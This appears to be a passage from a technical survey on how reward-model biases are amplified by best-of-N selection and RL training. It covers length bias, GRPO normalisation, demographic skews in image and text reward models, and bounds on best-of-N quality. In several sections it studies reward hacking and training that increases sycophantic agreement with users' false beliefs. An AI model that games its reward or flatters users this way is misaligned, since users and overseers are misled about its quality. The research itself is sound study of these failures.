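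The KL penalty does little to prevent a shift in how often a common attribute appears. Of the 50 nats in the table, only about 0.3 come from the changed mix of long and short answers, and the rest come from higher-scoring answers within each kind. Even a change from 50% long answers to 100% requires only 0.69 nats if nothing else changes. A limit on total divergence that is loose enough to allow useful gains in quality therefore also allows a complete shift in length.

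The 86% figure assumes that scores stay normally distributed far into the upper tail. At β = 10, the average output scores ten standard deviations above the base policy's average, and under a normal distribution the base policy would produce an output scoring that high about once in 10^23 attempts. The studies of reward-model tails in the previous section used at most thousands of scores per prompt. If the length bonus shrinks among very high-scoring answers, the share of long answers will be below 86%.

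Other score distributions give very different results:

- **Unequal spread.** If both kinds have the same average but the standard deviation is 1.1 for long answers and 1.0 for short ones, ideal training gives 64% long answers at 3.2 nats and practically 100% at 50 nats.
- **Gumbel scores.** With the same 55% win rate, the average of e^(β·r) is finite only while β is below 1 (in the distribution's own unit of scale). The odds factor then stays below 1.22 and the share below 55%, the same ceiling as for best-of-N.

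Liu and colleagues used the same reward model for best-of-64 and for GRPO training, which allows one direct comparison. For Qwen3-4B, the share of needlessly verbose answers was ten percentage points higher after training than among best-of-64 winners, while for Llama-3.2-3B the two shares were about equal. The samples were small, and we can't use these results to test the formula without the KL divergences of the trained policies.

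The β in the table applies to scores measured in standard deviations, whereas Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) use raw Bradley-Terry scores for an example in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They suppose that stressful working conditions raise labellers' preference for one answer over another from 50% to 53%. A reward model that fits the new preference exactly scores that answer 0.12 higher, and training multiplies its odds against the other answer by e^(0.12·β). At β = 10, an answer that started at 50% rises to 77%. They call their parameter values illustrative and say that the size of the effect in real systems remains to be measured.

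### Repeated rounds

Some training procedures repeat a simpler step. They sample outputs, keep the winners, train the next model on them, and start again with that model. With best-of-2 and a win rate of 55%, each round changes the share p of long answers to

p + 0.1 · p(1 − p)

The share rises from 50% to 62% after 5 rounds, 73% after 10 and 89% after 20. Each round adds at most 2.5 points, so someone who compares only consecutive models could easily miss the trend.

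The calculation assumes that each new model reproduces the mix of winners, that neither original data nor a KL penalty keeps it close to the starting model, and that the win rate stays at 55%. The last assumption is the most doubtful. If a fixed reward model with normal scores picks the winners and each new model copies their whole distribution, two rounds of best-of-2 are equivalent to best-of-4, and 20 rounds to best-of-1,048,576. The share of long answers is then about 70%, not 89%. With every round, the winners' scores get closer together and the length bonus decides fewer comparisons. For the win rate to stay at 55%, each round would need new variation in the scores or fresh randomness in how winners are chosen.

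Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse a process with such randomness. Users see K outputs and pick one with Bradley-Terry probabilities, and the next model trains on the picks. If K is 2 and users choose the long answer in 55% of mixed pairs, their general formula implies that one round changes the share of long answers from p to p + 0.1 · p(1 − p). For very large K, each round multiplies an output's probability by e^r, up to a constant, so t rounds give the ideal solution of KL-penalised training with β = t. With the same 55% preference, 20 such rounds would give 98% long answers. They prove that if no original data is mixed in, the model ends up producing only outputs with the highest reward.

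Their experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. In each round the model generated 50,000 images, a simulated user selected 2,500 of them, and the model trained on the selection. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane, the model collapsed to aeroplanes within ten rounds. In a second experiment the reward was the classifier's confidence in the class it considered most likely. This reward doesn't specify a class, but the classifier is more confident about some classes than others, and the class shares steadily diverged.

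When Ferbach and colleagues gave real images two thirds of the training weight, the class shares stayed roughly equal, and the average reward still rose before levelling off. With the same mixture, the share of long answers in the 55% example would stay at about 51%, no matter how many rounds followed.

The effects of selection don't always compound in one direction. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026), two image models train partly on each other's selected outputs. In some settings both converge to strongly warm or cool colours, but stronger selection for one model can lower the other model's reward. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) shows that the average reward may oscillate when some of the selected data conflicts with users' preferences.

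Wolf and colleagues provide evidence against simple compounding in language models. They ran four rounds of reinforcement learning. Before each round, they collected new preferences on the latest policy's outputs, using a larger reward model in place of human labellers. When they trained each new reward model on all the preferences collected so far and restarted the policy from its original weights, the gap between the proxy reward and the larger model's score shrank from round to round. Policies that continued from the previous round's weights did much worse. They did not recover from early overoptimisation, and their average score from the larger model did not rise above zero in rounds three and four.

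Restarting the policy removes its accumulated shift, and new labels correct errors that the old reward model made on unfamiliar outputs. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) also restarted the policy each round. The share of an unwanted attribute rose steeply in the early rounds but much less by the fifth, after the reward model had been retrained repeatedly. But new labels may not remove a preference that the labellers themselves hold. Wolf and colleagues could not test for this because their simulated labeller defined the true reward.

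### When all the answers are equally good

A small bias can also gain influence within a single training run, because GRPO usually normalises scores by their group's standard deviation. Suppose a group has four long and four short answers, and the reward model gives the long ones a bonus of 0.02. If the answers' quality has a standard deviation of 1, the normalised scores of long and short answers differ by only 0.02 on average. If all eight are equally good and the reward model has no other errors, the standard deviation is 0.01. The long answers then get +1 and the short ones −1, a difference of 2, so the same bonus has 100 times as large an effect on the update.

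In the ideal solution, this division roughly amounts to giving each prompt its own β, which is largest where the scores differ least. As training makes the answers to a prompt more uniform in quality, the bias can become the main thing left to learn from that prompt. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) notes that a group of identical scores gives no learning signal. Yes-or-no verifiers therefore don't have this problem once every answer is correct, but learned reward models still can, because they almost never give identical scores.

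The extreme case is a group of two, where normalisation keeps only the sign of the score difference, as Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that the training objective for such groups depends only on the pairwise win rate. If the answers are equally good and the scores have no random error, a length bonus of any size makes the long answer win 100% of mixed pairs. The push towards long answers depends on how far the win rate is from 50%, so it is ten times as strong here as at a win rate of 55%.

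Real scores also contain random error, which keeps the standard deviation from shrinking to almost nothing. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) shows that dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies this error when the true differences are small. Unlike a length bonus, random error tends to cancel out over many prompts. In the paper's experiments with Llama-3.1-8B and a Bradley-Terry reward model, removing the division raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares answers, from 57.0% to 61.2% and made the answers slightly more varied. On mathematics problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards, the division made little difference.

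Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, describe an example of the effect in image generation. The reward models they tested gave nearly identical scores to similar images, and GRPO magnified the small differences. The images became oversaturated with one reward model and unnaturally dark with another, while the reward kept rising. Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by replacing each score with the image's win rate against the rest of its group. They also switched to a reward model that compares images in pairs. Win rates alone would not remove a consistent bias between equally good images, since even a tiny bonus could decide every comparison.

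It is less clear how often normalisation does serious harm. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) calculates the push exactly for groups of 8 and finds that it can be large when every attempt is valid and the rewards barely differ. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) studies recommendations scored by the share of 40 people who named an item, and proves that in the worst case one person's vote can count as much as all 40. One such run diverged, and its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47. But another model trained normally with a control on length, and normalising each group improved some results.

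### The sycophancy test

In Shapira and colleagues' sycophancy experiment, described in the previous section, the sign of the reward gap predicted whether best-of-N would raise or lower agreement with users' false beliefs. The gap was positive on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

The user expressed the false belief either by suggesting a wrong answer or by challenging the model's previous answer and asking whether it was sure. Positive gaps were slightly more common after a challenge. The three reward models had similar rates of positive gaps despite their different sizes, so using a larger model did not help within the range tested.

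To see whether training has a similar effect, the researchers compared a public Llama 3 model with a version trained further by PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The PPO version agreed with users' false beliefs more often. This fits the theory, but the researchers do not say that any of the three reward models they tested was used in that training. The increase could come from a different reward model with different gaps, or from some other part of the training.

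The overall increase doesn't follow directly from the measured gaps either. The gaps were negative on most prompts, and the small-β formula predicts less agreement on those prompts. Because the formula weights each gap by p(1 − p), agreement could still rise on average if the positive gaps were larger or occurred on prompts where the original model was less certain. The paper does not report that calculation.

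The experiment therefore supports the predicted direction of the shift, prompt by prompt, for best-of-N, but not its predicted size in a full training run. A direct test would be to train one policy against one of the measured reward models at several penalty strengths, and record the KL divergence and the rate of agreement separately for prompts with positive and negative gaps.

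## What happens to demographic balance when a reward model selects or trains?

If a reward model scores pictures of White doctors slightly higher than equally good pictures of Black doctors, selection and training both raise the share of White doctors, by the same reasoning as for long and short answers. But a reward model's scores can differ between groups without changing the outputs.

### Which differences in scores matter?

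In the doctors example, the pictures differ in whom they show. Because they all come from the same prompt, a difference in their scores changes which one best-of-N returns and which ones training makes more likely. The same is true of answers in different dialects.

A reward model can also give the same answer different scores when the prompt mentions a different group. Suppose a savings plan scores 2.3 if the user mentions being white and 2.0 if the user mentions being black. If every possible answer loses the same 0.3 points, the ranking of the answers and the gaps between their scores stay the same. Best-of-N then returns the same answers for both prompts, and KL-penalised training leads to the same policy. The 0.3 points matter only when someone compares scores across prompts, for example by discarding all training examples that score below 2.1. But if some answers lose more points than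 others, a different answer can score highest, and black and white users then get different advice.

Reward models may also match the opinions of some groups better than those of others. If the policy gives varying opinions in reply to the same prompt, selecting or training with such a reward model changes which opinions the outputs express, though not necessarily which people they depict.

A disparity in scores is therefore no proof of a skew in outputs, and much of the research has measured scores alone.

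### Image reward models: the scores

Reward models for images score how good a picture is for a given text prompt. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested both the models' scores and the pictures that result from optimising those scores. Three of the models (PickScore, ImageReward and HPS) learned from people's judgements of generated images. Two others, CLIP and VQAScore, measure how well a picture matches its prompt.

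To examine the scores, the researchers used three collections of matched images, which are similar except for the race and gender of the people shown. One collection contains only faces, and the other two show people in various occupations and settings. The reward models scored each image against prompts that named an occupation or a trait. The researchers then ranked the racial groups within each matched set and used a regression to estimate how much race and gender changed the score.

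HPS and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest on average and images of Asian people lowest, even when the prompt described a "dishonest" person. VQAScore ranked images of White people highest for flattering prompts but much lower for unflattering ones. CLIP generally ranked images of Black people last.

Gender affected scores most when the prompt named an occupation, and the differences followed US employment statistics. Men scored higher for occupations in which most workers are men, and women scored higher for many of those in which most are women. Selecting on such scores would tend to push each occupation further towards its majority gender. However, men still scored higher in a substantial number of mostly female occupations, while women did not score higher in mostly male ones.

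The matched images sometimes also differed in earrings, facial hair or background, so race and gender may not account for the whole difference. Average ranks also don't show which group dominates the highest scores, and best-of-N selects the highest-scoring outputs.

### Image reward models: the outputs

An image generator starts from random noise and turns it into a picture. To see what the reward models would do to the outputs, Abdel Magid and colleagues kept the generator and the prompt fixed and changed the noise in 100 small steps:

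new noise = old noise + step size × gradient of (regularisation term + λ × reward)

The gradient is the direction in which a small change increases the quantity in brackets the most. The regularisation term keeps the noise from becoming too unusual, and λ sets the weight of the reward. The researchers did this with three fast generators: SDXL-Turbo, PixArt-α DMD and SD-Turbo.

In one experiment, each prompt named one of 15 occupations but no race or gender, and the starting images showed men and women whom a classifier labelled Asian, Black, Latino or White. After optimisation with HPS, the classifier labelled 89.2% of the initially non-White images as White. The figure was 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. Images that started out White nearly always stayed White. More than 39% of the images of women became images of men with ImageReward, and more than 26% did with CLIP.

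In another experiment, the prompts did state a gender, and usually an everyday activity such as riding a bike or eating a pizza. Optimising for PickScore raised the share of images that an automatic filter flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe. The share rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The worst combination, PickScore with PixArt-α DMD, raised it by 25 points.

The prompt fixed the gender, so this second result concerns how the pictures show women rather than how many women they show. The filter may flag women's bodies more readily than men's, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The researchers also used a separate program that labels parts of the image to measure how much of the visible person was bare skin, and that share rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

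### How much of the shift comes from the reward model?

The 89.2% for HPS doesn't predict what best-of-N would return. Best-of-N picks among images the generator produced, while gradient search changes a single image step by step and can reach images that random sampling would almost never produce. If half the starting images had been White and nearly all of those stayed White, the HPS result would correspond to a final share of about 95%. For best-of-64 to reach 95% from an evenly mixed pool, HPS would have to score the White image higher in nearly 80% of mixed pairs, assuming each group's scores are normally distributed with the same spread. The average ranks in the audit don't establish whether HPS has a preference that strong.

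The starting images are a more serious problem. Generators seldom produce a Black woman when the prompt only asks for a doctor, so the researchers had to search for starting noise that would produce one. They used 200 steps with a prompt that included the gender and another 200 with the neutral prompt, and steered the image towards reference images of the intended group. Noise found this way may be fragile, in that almost any further change could lead back to the generator's usual doctor, who is probably White. The generator would then account for part of the 89.2%.

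When Abdel Magid and colleagues minimised the reward instead of maximising it, non-White images mostly kept their classification. This is evidence against drift back to the generator's habits as the full explanation, since drift alone should have produced White faces in both runs. The minimising run isn't a perfect control, however. With HPS and ImageReward, the classifier also labelled more non-Black images as Black, and minimising a quality score might darken or damage a picture enough to mislead a classifier.

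The best comparison would be a reward that has learned nothing from people or data, optimised from the same starting images. The study includes one, Incompression, which depends only on the amount of fine detail in the picture. But the text gives no figures for how many faces turned White under it, so we can't separate the reward models' contribution from ordinary drift. The study also describes Incompression inconsistently, as favouring fine detail in the main text and as penalising it in the appendix.

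The classifier may also overstate the shift towards White faces, because it and several of the rewards depend on CLIP. It uses CLIP to convert each picture into a list of numbers, then picks the race and gender whose average is closest. Those averages come from photographs of people who reported their own race and gender. CLIP also helped to construct the starting images and serves as one of the rewards, and HPS and PickScore were developed from it. Optimising a CLIP-based score could therefore move the numbers towards the White average further than the visible face has changed. The published examples do show visibly different people, but ratings by human viewers would better measure how often this happens.

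The three percentages are also hard to compare because the reward weight was 5 for HPS, 1 for ImageReward and 0.01 for CLIP, and the scores have different scales. CLIP's lower figure may reflect weaker optimisation as much as a weaker preference.

The two reward models that ranked White people highest in the audit also produced the largest shifts, and reversing the reward changed the result. This is good evidence for the direction of the effect, but its size under best-of-N or ordinary training is unknown.

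According to Abdel Magid and colleagues, *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) mainly examines how tuning on preferences affects bias in generated videos, and it found that the preference data behind HPS and PickScore already contains gender and racial preferences. If the preferences are in the data, a reward model that fits the data perfectly will learn them too, and higher accuracy on similar data won't remove them.

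### Text reward models: three studies of scores alone

None of the next three studies selected outputs or trained a policy, so their results are score disparities only.

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They used fixed rules to translate the prompt and both answers in 1,843 benchmark items from mainstream English. Pairwise accuracy fell for every model, by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. One prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. A reward model correctly scored the refusal higher in mainstream English, but after translation it scored the answer that gave the PIN higher.

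All 17 models also scored the mainstream version of an answer above its translation into African American Language, even when the prompt was in African American Language. But rule-based translation can produce awkward text, and a reward model may penalise the awkwardness rather than the dialect. On 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, six models significantly preferred the mainstream version, nine preferred the African American Language version, and two had no clear preference. Those texts were mostly tweets, scored without a prompt, so they aren't a fair test of how the models score chatbot answers either.

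The effect on outputs is also unclear. If a policy answers almost entirely in mainstream English, the reward model has few answers in the other dialect to choose from, so its preference for mainstream English would mostly keep those answers rare. The drop in accuracy could matter more, because it means worse selection for some users. But Mire and colleagues measured the drop after translating both the prompts and the answers into the dialect, whereas real users of the dialect would usually get answers in mainstream English.

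*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on public preference data, then tested them by adding a short sentence to the start of otherwise identical answers. With a Llama 2 reward model trained on legal advice from Reddit, an answer beginning "I am a woman." scored higher than the same answer beginning "I am a man." in 90% of comparisons, and higher than the answer with no added sentence in 98.8%. "I am black." scored higher than "I am white." in 79%. Adding "I am a woman." to only the worse of two answers lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points.

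The direction of the bias depended on the training data. Reward models trained on Reddit data generally scored "woman" above "man" and "black" above "white". Those trained on Anthropic's data, in which a language model wrote the answers, scored the answer with nothing added highest and usually scored "white" above "black". The underlying language models had different biases before this training, but those trained on the same data ended up with similar ones. Kumar and colleagues conclude that most of the bias comes from the preference data.

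These preferences are very large, but they are for a sentence that a chatbot hardly ever writes. Best-of-N could select an answer containing it only if the policy produced one, so the effect on ordinary outputs should be small. Reinforcement learning could make the sentence common if the policy wrote it occasionally and the KL penalty was weak, but the study didn't test this.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, examined whose opinions reward models favour. Seven open reward models scored each possible answer to 493 questions from American opinion surveys. Elle converted the scores into probabilities and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The overall closeness of the match depended mostly on the model, but the ranking of groups was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The closest matches were with people from the American South and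 people with less formal education. Prompting a reward model to answer as a member of a group did not reliably bring its scores closer to that group's views.

Elle's conversion gives each answer a probability proportional to e^r. KL-penalised training at β = 1 would ideally produce the same distribution if the policy initially chose all the answers equally often. Harder optimisation concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring answer, and best-of-N with many draws would return that answer nearly every time. The group that matches best at β = 1 may then no longer be the best match.

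A less political explanation for the ranking is also possible. If a reward model scores all the answers to a question about equally, its distribution over them is nearly even, which best fits groups whose members disagree a lot. It fits groups with strong shared views badly, and the poor matches did include people with more extreme political ideologies and some religious groups. The seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may produce a different ranking.

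### The same answer under two prompts

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (October 2026), Demir, Shen and colleagues measured how much the group named in a prompt changes an answer's reward score. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in saying "white" or "black", or "male" or "female", on topics where race or gender shouldn't affect the answer. A small language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 scored every answer under both prompts of its pair. The researchers kept only answers without words such as "she" or "black" that would need changing for the other group, so both scores are for identical text.

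| | White against black | Male against female |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons in which the white or male prompt gave the higher score | 69.0% | 73.8% |
| Average advantage of that prompt, for answers written to it | 0.331 | 0.379 |
| Average advantage of that prompt, for answers written to the other one | 0.153 | 0.088 |
| Constant preference (average of the two advantages) | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Own-prompt bonus (half the difference between them) | 0.09 | 0.15 |

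Most of the apparently large bias in favour of white and male users (69.0% and 73.8%) has no effect on training. Like the 0.3 points in the savings-plan example, the constant preference adds the same amount to every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean and doesn't change which answer best-of-N returns.

The own-prompt bonus doesn't cancel, because answers to the same prompt receive different amounts of it. Switching from the female to the male prompt raises the scores of answers written to the male prompt by 0.379, but those of answers written to the female prompt by only 0.088, a difference of 0.291. If two such answers scored equally under the female prompt, the reward model would give the one written to the male prompt a 57% chance of being better under the male prompt. For race, the difference is 0.178 and the chance is 54%. GRPO thus rewards the policy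 for tailoring its answers to the demographic group, even though the topics give it no reason to.

Demir and colleagues then used GRPO to train a policy against this reward model, starting from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned only on conversations with no reference to people. After 1,000 steps, the policy's answers to the two prompts in a pair differed more than before. The reward model scored answers written for the group in the prompt higher than answers written for the other group, even after the researchers swapped the demographic words in the latter. Three AI judges rated the answers lower than before on all four criteria: consistent substance, equal assumptions about the person's abilities, consistent tone, and no needless comments about race or gender. The policy's yes-or-no decisions in a separate test also differed more between groups.

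One published pair of answers shows what tailoring can look like, although it comes from a run with one of the paper's less successful corrections. When asked about a male change management executive's role, the model included "Risk manager" and "Performance optimizer" among the tasks, while for a female executive it included "Gender Expertise & Inclusion Champion".

The starting model was unusually even-handed and not very helpful, so some widening might accompany any training that makes answers richer. But runs that added a penalty for differences between paired prompts reached about the same reward on neutral questions and got better ratings from the judges. At least some of the widening was therefore avoidable. (How such corrections work is the subject of a later section.)

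The judges often disagreed beyond what chance would explain, so single ratings are unreliable, though the comparison averages over many answers. On BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes, the policy trained with ordinary GRPO showed less bias than the starting model, so someone who relied on that test alone would have concluded that training had helped.

### Results that point the other way

Language models sometimes favour women, Black people or religious minorities. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven language models decide whether to interview job applicants, and changed details such as pronouns and first names in 1,336 applications. Every gender or race effect they list for this task favoured women or Black applicants, raising their chance of an interview by about 3 to 5 percentage points. In loan decisions, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants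 from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often.

That study measured decisions by ordinary language models, not reward model scores. It also listed only effects that the models rarely gave as a reason, so it doesn't estimate their total bias. A reward model built on one of these language models wouldn't necessarily inherit its preference, because Kumar and colleagues found that preference data largely overrides the underlying model's earlier preferences. The hiring results do show that one can't infer the direction of a model's bias from familiar human prejudices.

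The direction can even change with the instruction. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked three language models to choose 10 posts out of 100, from a pool written by 1,000 people whose age, race, gender and other characteristics were known from a survey. This is closer to best-of-N than a yes-or-no decision is, because the posts compete for places. However, people wrote the posts, and no reward model scored them.

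The models saw only the text of the posts, but their selections were still demographically skewed. On average, the share of authors aged 65 and over was 3.5 percentage points higher among the chosen posts than among the rest. Black authors' share was lower with all three models, by 1.6 to 2.7 points. Two models favoured men and one slightly favoured women. When the instruction asked for controversial posts, the skews towards authors aged 65 and over and towards men both reached 11.5 points. When it asked for popular posts, the share of authors aged 65 and over was 1.7 points lower among the chosen posts, and the skew towards men was close to zero.

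Part of this skew comes from the content of the posts. News and social issues were the topic of 49% of posts by the oldest authors and 15% of those by the youngest. The models strongly favoured posts on these topics, and they also favoured longer posts. When Pagan and colleagues controlled for topic, length, tone and similar features, the demographic effects typically shrank by about a third, but most remained. Telling the models the authors' demographics changed little once they had information about likes and followers.

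A reward model could therefore skew the demographic balance without responding directly to race, age or gender. If one group tends to write longer texts, a bonus for length is enough to favor that group. An audit that changes the named group but not the text would miss this.

Training can also reduce measured bias if the reward penalises it. In *BiasGRPO*, Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) built a small reward model that scores how biased a sentence is, then used it with GRPO to train Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model. GRPO lowered measured bias on all three of their benchmarks, and by more than two other training methods did. Two of the benchmarks measure toxic language in free text. The third, BBQ, measures how often the model identifies questions about ambiguous situations as unanswerable.

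Demir and colleagues found the opposite when they trained on a general reward for helpful answers, but the two results are compatible because each policy moved towards what its reward model scored highly. The improvement on BBQ is weaker evidence than it seems, because Reddy and colleagues had used sentences from BBQ to build the reward model. Less toxic language also doesn't guarantee equal treatment, since a polite answer can still give a woman different career advice from a man.

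## Does a low pairwise error rate keep quality rising as more samples are drawn?

A low pairwise error rate guarantees good results from best-of-N only while N is small. A reward model that misranks 20% of pairs can keep improving the returned output up to very large N, or it can do slightly worse than a random pick at N = 5 and far worse at N = 20. The outcome depends on which pairs it misranks. On tasks with checkable answers, quality has mostly kept rising or levelled off as N grew, and the clearest falls came from reward models that ranked answers poorly.

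### A rising proxy reward and a falling true reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured reward hacking, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and scored the results with the large one.

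The true reward first rose and then fell. For best-of-N, the curves closely followed

gain in true reward = d · (a − b·d), where d = √(KL divergence)

The constants a and b differ between reward models. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that d, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The gain falls slowly as N increases because the KL divergence of best-of-N grows only like ln N. If the gain peaked at N = 64, it would reach zero at about N = 900,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from results up to N = 1,000 and then confirmed it with a run up to N = 60,000.

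Larger reward models and more training data gave higher true rewards and less hacking. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons may also withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size or amount of training data, but the evidence for this is weak. Average performance on pairs is therefore informative, but it doesn't explain why the true reward falls in the first place.

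One simple explanation fails. Suppose each score is the output's quality plus an independent, normally distributed error, and quality is normally distributed too. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of score then brings, on average, this much extra quality:

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the two variances are equal, quality rises by half a point for each extra point of score. Quality then rises more slowly than the score but never falls, so the fall in their experiments must come from another kind of error.

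Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the number of comparisons limits the gain. In their model, the true rewards of different outputs are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, and

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all outputs that could answer a given prompt. M sets a limit because M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, and in this model they give no information about any other output. About 2pM of those outputs suit the prompt, and the best of 2pM normal draws lies at most about √(2 ln(2pM)) standard deviations above the average. Doubling this limit requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power.

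To test the formula, they had a reward model with 70 billion parameters label up to 300,000 pairs and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the labels. A curve of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gain. For best-of-N, K is about ln N − 1, so the largest useful N grows at most in proportion to the number of comparisons. Beyond that N the bound is flat, which explains why the gain stops growing but doesn't predict that it will fall.

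### The N·ε bound

Sriraman and Block start from the pairwise error rate ε, the share of pairs of base-policy outputs that the reward model misranks. They measure quality by win rate, which is how often the returned output is truly better than a fresh random output from the base policy. A random pick wins 50% of the time, and best-of-N with a perfect reward model wins N/(N + 1) of the time.

The main step in their argument is short. Best-of-N can return an output only if it is among the N draws, so it makes no output more than N times as likely as the base policy does. Now compare the returned output with a fresh random one. If the returned output were an ordinary draw, the reward model would misjudge this comparison with probability ε. Because every output is at most N times as likely as in an ordinary draw, the probability is now at most N·ε. By the reward model's own scores the returned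 output wins N/(N + 1) of these comparisons, so, leaving ties aside,

true win rate ≥ N/(N + 1) − N·ε

With ε = 1%, this guarantees 81% at N = 10 and nothing by N = 100. With ε = 20%, the guarantee at N = 2 is 27%, which is worse than a random pick achieves, and at N = 5, N·ε reaches 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. Reward models often misrank 20% of pairs or more, so the bound is uninformative for most uses of best-of-N.

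A direct calculation for N = 2 gives a better guarantee. A reward model with 80% accuracy picks the better of two outputs 80% of the time. Even if its mistakes fall on the pairs with the largest differences in quality, the win rate is about 53%.

Sriraman and Block prove a more general theorem that compares best-of-N with any other policy. Up to constants and logarithms, best-of-N's win rate falls short of the other policy's by at most N·ε plus a coverage term. The coverage term is the part of the other policy's probability that exceeds about N times the base policy's. For example, a policy that always returns one of the best 1% of outputs makes each of them 100 times as likely as the base policy does, so the coverage term is close to 1 for small N and disappears once N is somewhat above 100. The best N is therefore intermediate, large enough for the samples to include the best outputs but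 small enough to limit the influence of errors.

They also prove a nearly matching lower bound for every method that only draws samples from the base policy and reads their scores. Given such a method, they pick a set of outputs that it rarely returns and that has at most probability ε under the base policy, then suppose that these outputs are excellent but the reward model's scores don't reflect this. The error rate stays below ε, yet a better-informed policy could return these outputs often and do better than the method. A different selection rule can't fix this, because the scores don't show which outputs are underrated. However, the construction concerns unrecognised good outputs, so it doesn't show that quality falls as N grows, which would require bad outputs with high scores.

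### Two reward models with 80% accuracy

Suppose one reward model adds an independent normal error to each output's quality, with a standard deviation 0.73 times that of quality. It misranks 20% of pairs. A second reward model ranks outputs correctly, except that it puts the worst 11.3% above all the others. It misranks exactly the pairs with one output from this group and one from outside it, which is also 20% of pairs. The table gives the true win rate of the returned output.

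| N | Perfect ranking | Independent normal errors | Worst 11.3% ranked on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 63% | 57% |
| 5 | 83% | 77% | 50% |
| 20 | 95% | 89% | 16% |
| 64 | 98% | 94% | 10% |

With normal errors, best-of-N loses little compared with a perfect ranking, so the N·ε bound is far too pessimistic there. With the misplaced group, the gain has vanished by N = 5, which is also where the bound stops guaranteeing anything. The bound can't be much tighter because it has to hold for both kinds of reward model.

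### Sampling from a fixed top fraction

The bound worsens with N because best-of-N can make an output up to N times as likely as it is in a single draw. Sriraman and Block therefore propose capping that factor at a fixed M. Their method draws N outputs, keeps the N/M with the highest scores, and returns one of these at random. With M = 10, it returns the top output when N = 10 and a random one of the top 100 when N = 1,000. Up to constants, the loss is at most the sum of M·ε, the coverage term for M, and 1/N, so drawing more samples no longer weakens the guarantee.

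In the example with the misplaced group, picking at random from the top half of a large pool gives a win rate of 64%, while best-of-N peaks at 57% and then collapses. But with the reward model that has normal errors, the same rule gives only 69%, while best-of-64 gives 94%. Choosing M therefore means guessing how bad the highest-scoring outputs are. Sriraman and Block note that M needs tuning, and they expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual method where a fall at large N is not a concern.

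Aminian and colleagues study a softer version of best-of-N that has a similar effect. It picks one of the N candidates at random, each with probability proportional to e^(β·score), where scores are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. No output becomes more than e^β times as likely as under the base policy, however many candidates are drawn. Their theory and experiments indicate that softening helps most when the reward model is poor.

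### Win rate or average quality?

A win rate counts a slightly worse output and a disastrous one as one loss each. Suppose a reward model gives its highest scores to the 1% of outputs that contain dangerous advice. Best-of-10 then returns such an output about 10% of the time. The win rate is still about 82%, but the average quality could be terrible if the advice does enough harm. Sriraman and Block confirm that a small pairwise error gives no guarantee about average true reward.

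*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses the average reward of best-of-N. According to Sriraman and Block, it assumes that the scores are numerically close to the true rewards, with a small mean squared error on the base policy's outputs. Under this assumption, the loss from errors grows more slowly with N. If s is the root mean squared error, the reward model overestimates the average reward of best-of-N by at most about √N · s. This follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, because the square of the factor by which best-of-N reweights outputs averages at most N.

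A reward model can have a low pairwise error rate and a high squared error, or the reverse. Rescaling the scores changes the squared error but not the ranking. If most outputs are almost equally good, tiny errors in the scores can misrank nearly half of all pairs while the squared error stays close to zero.

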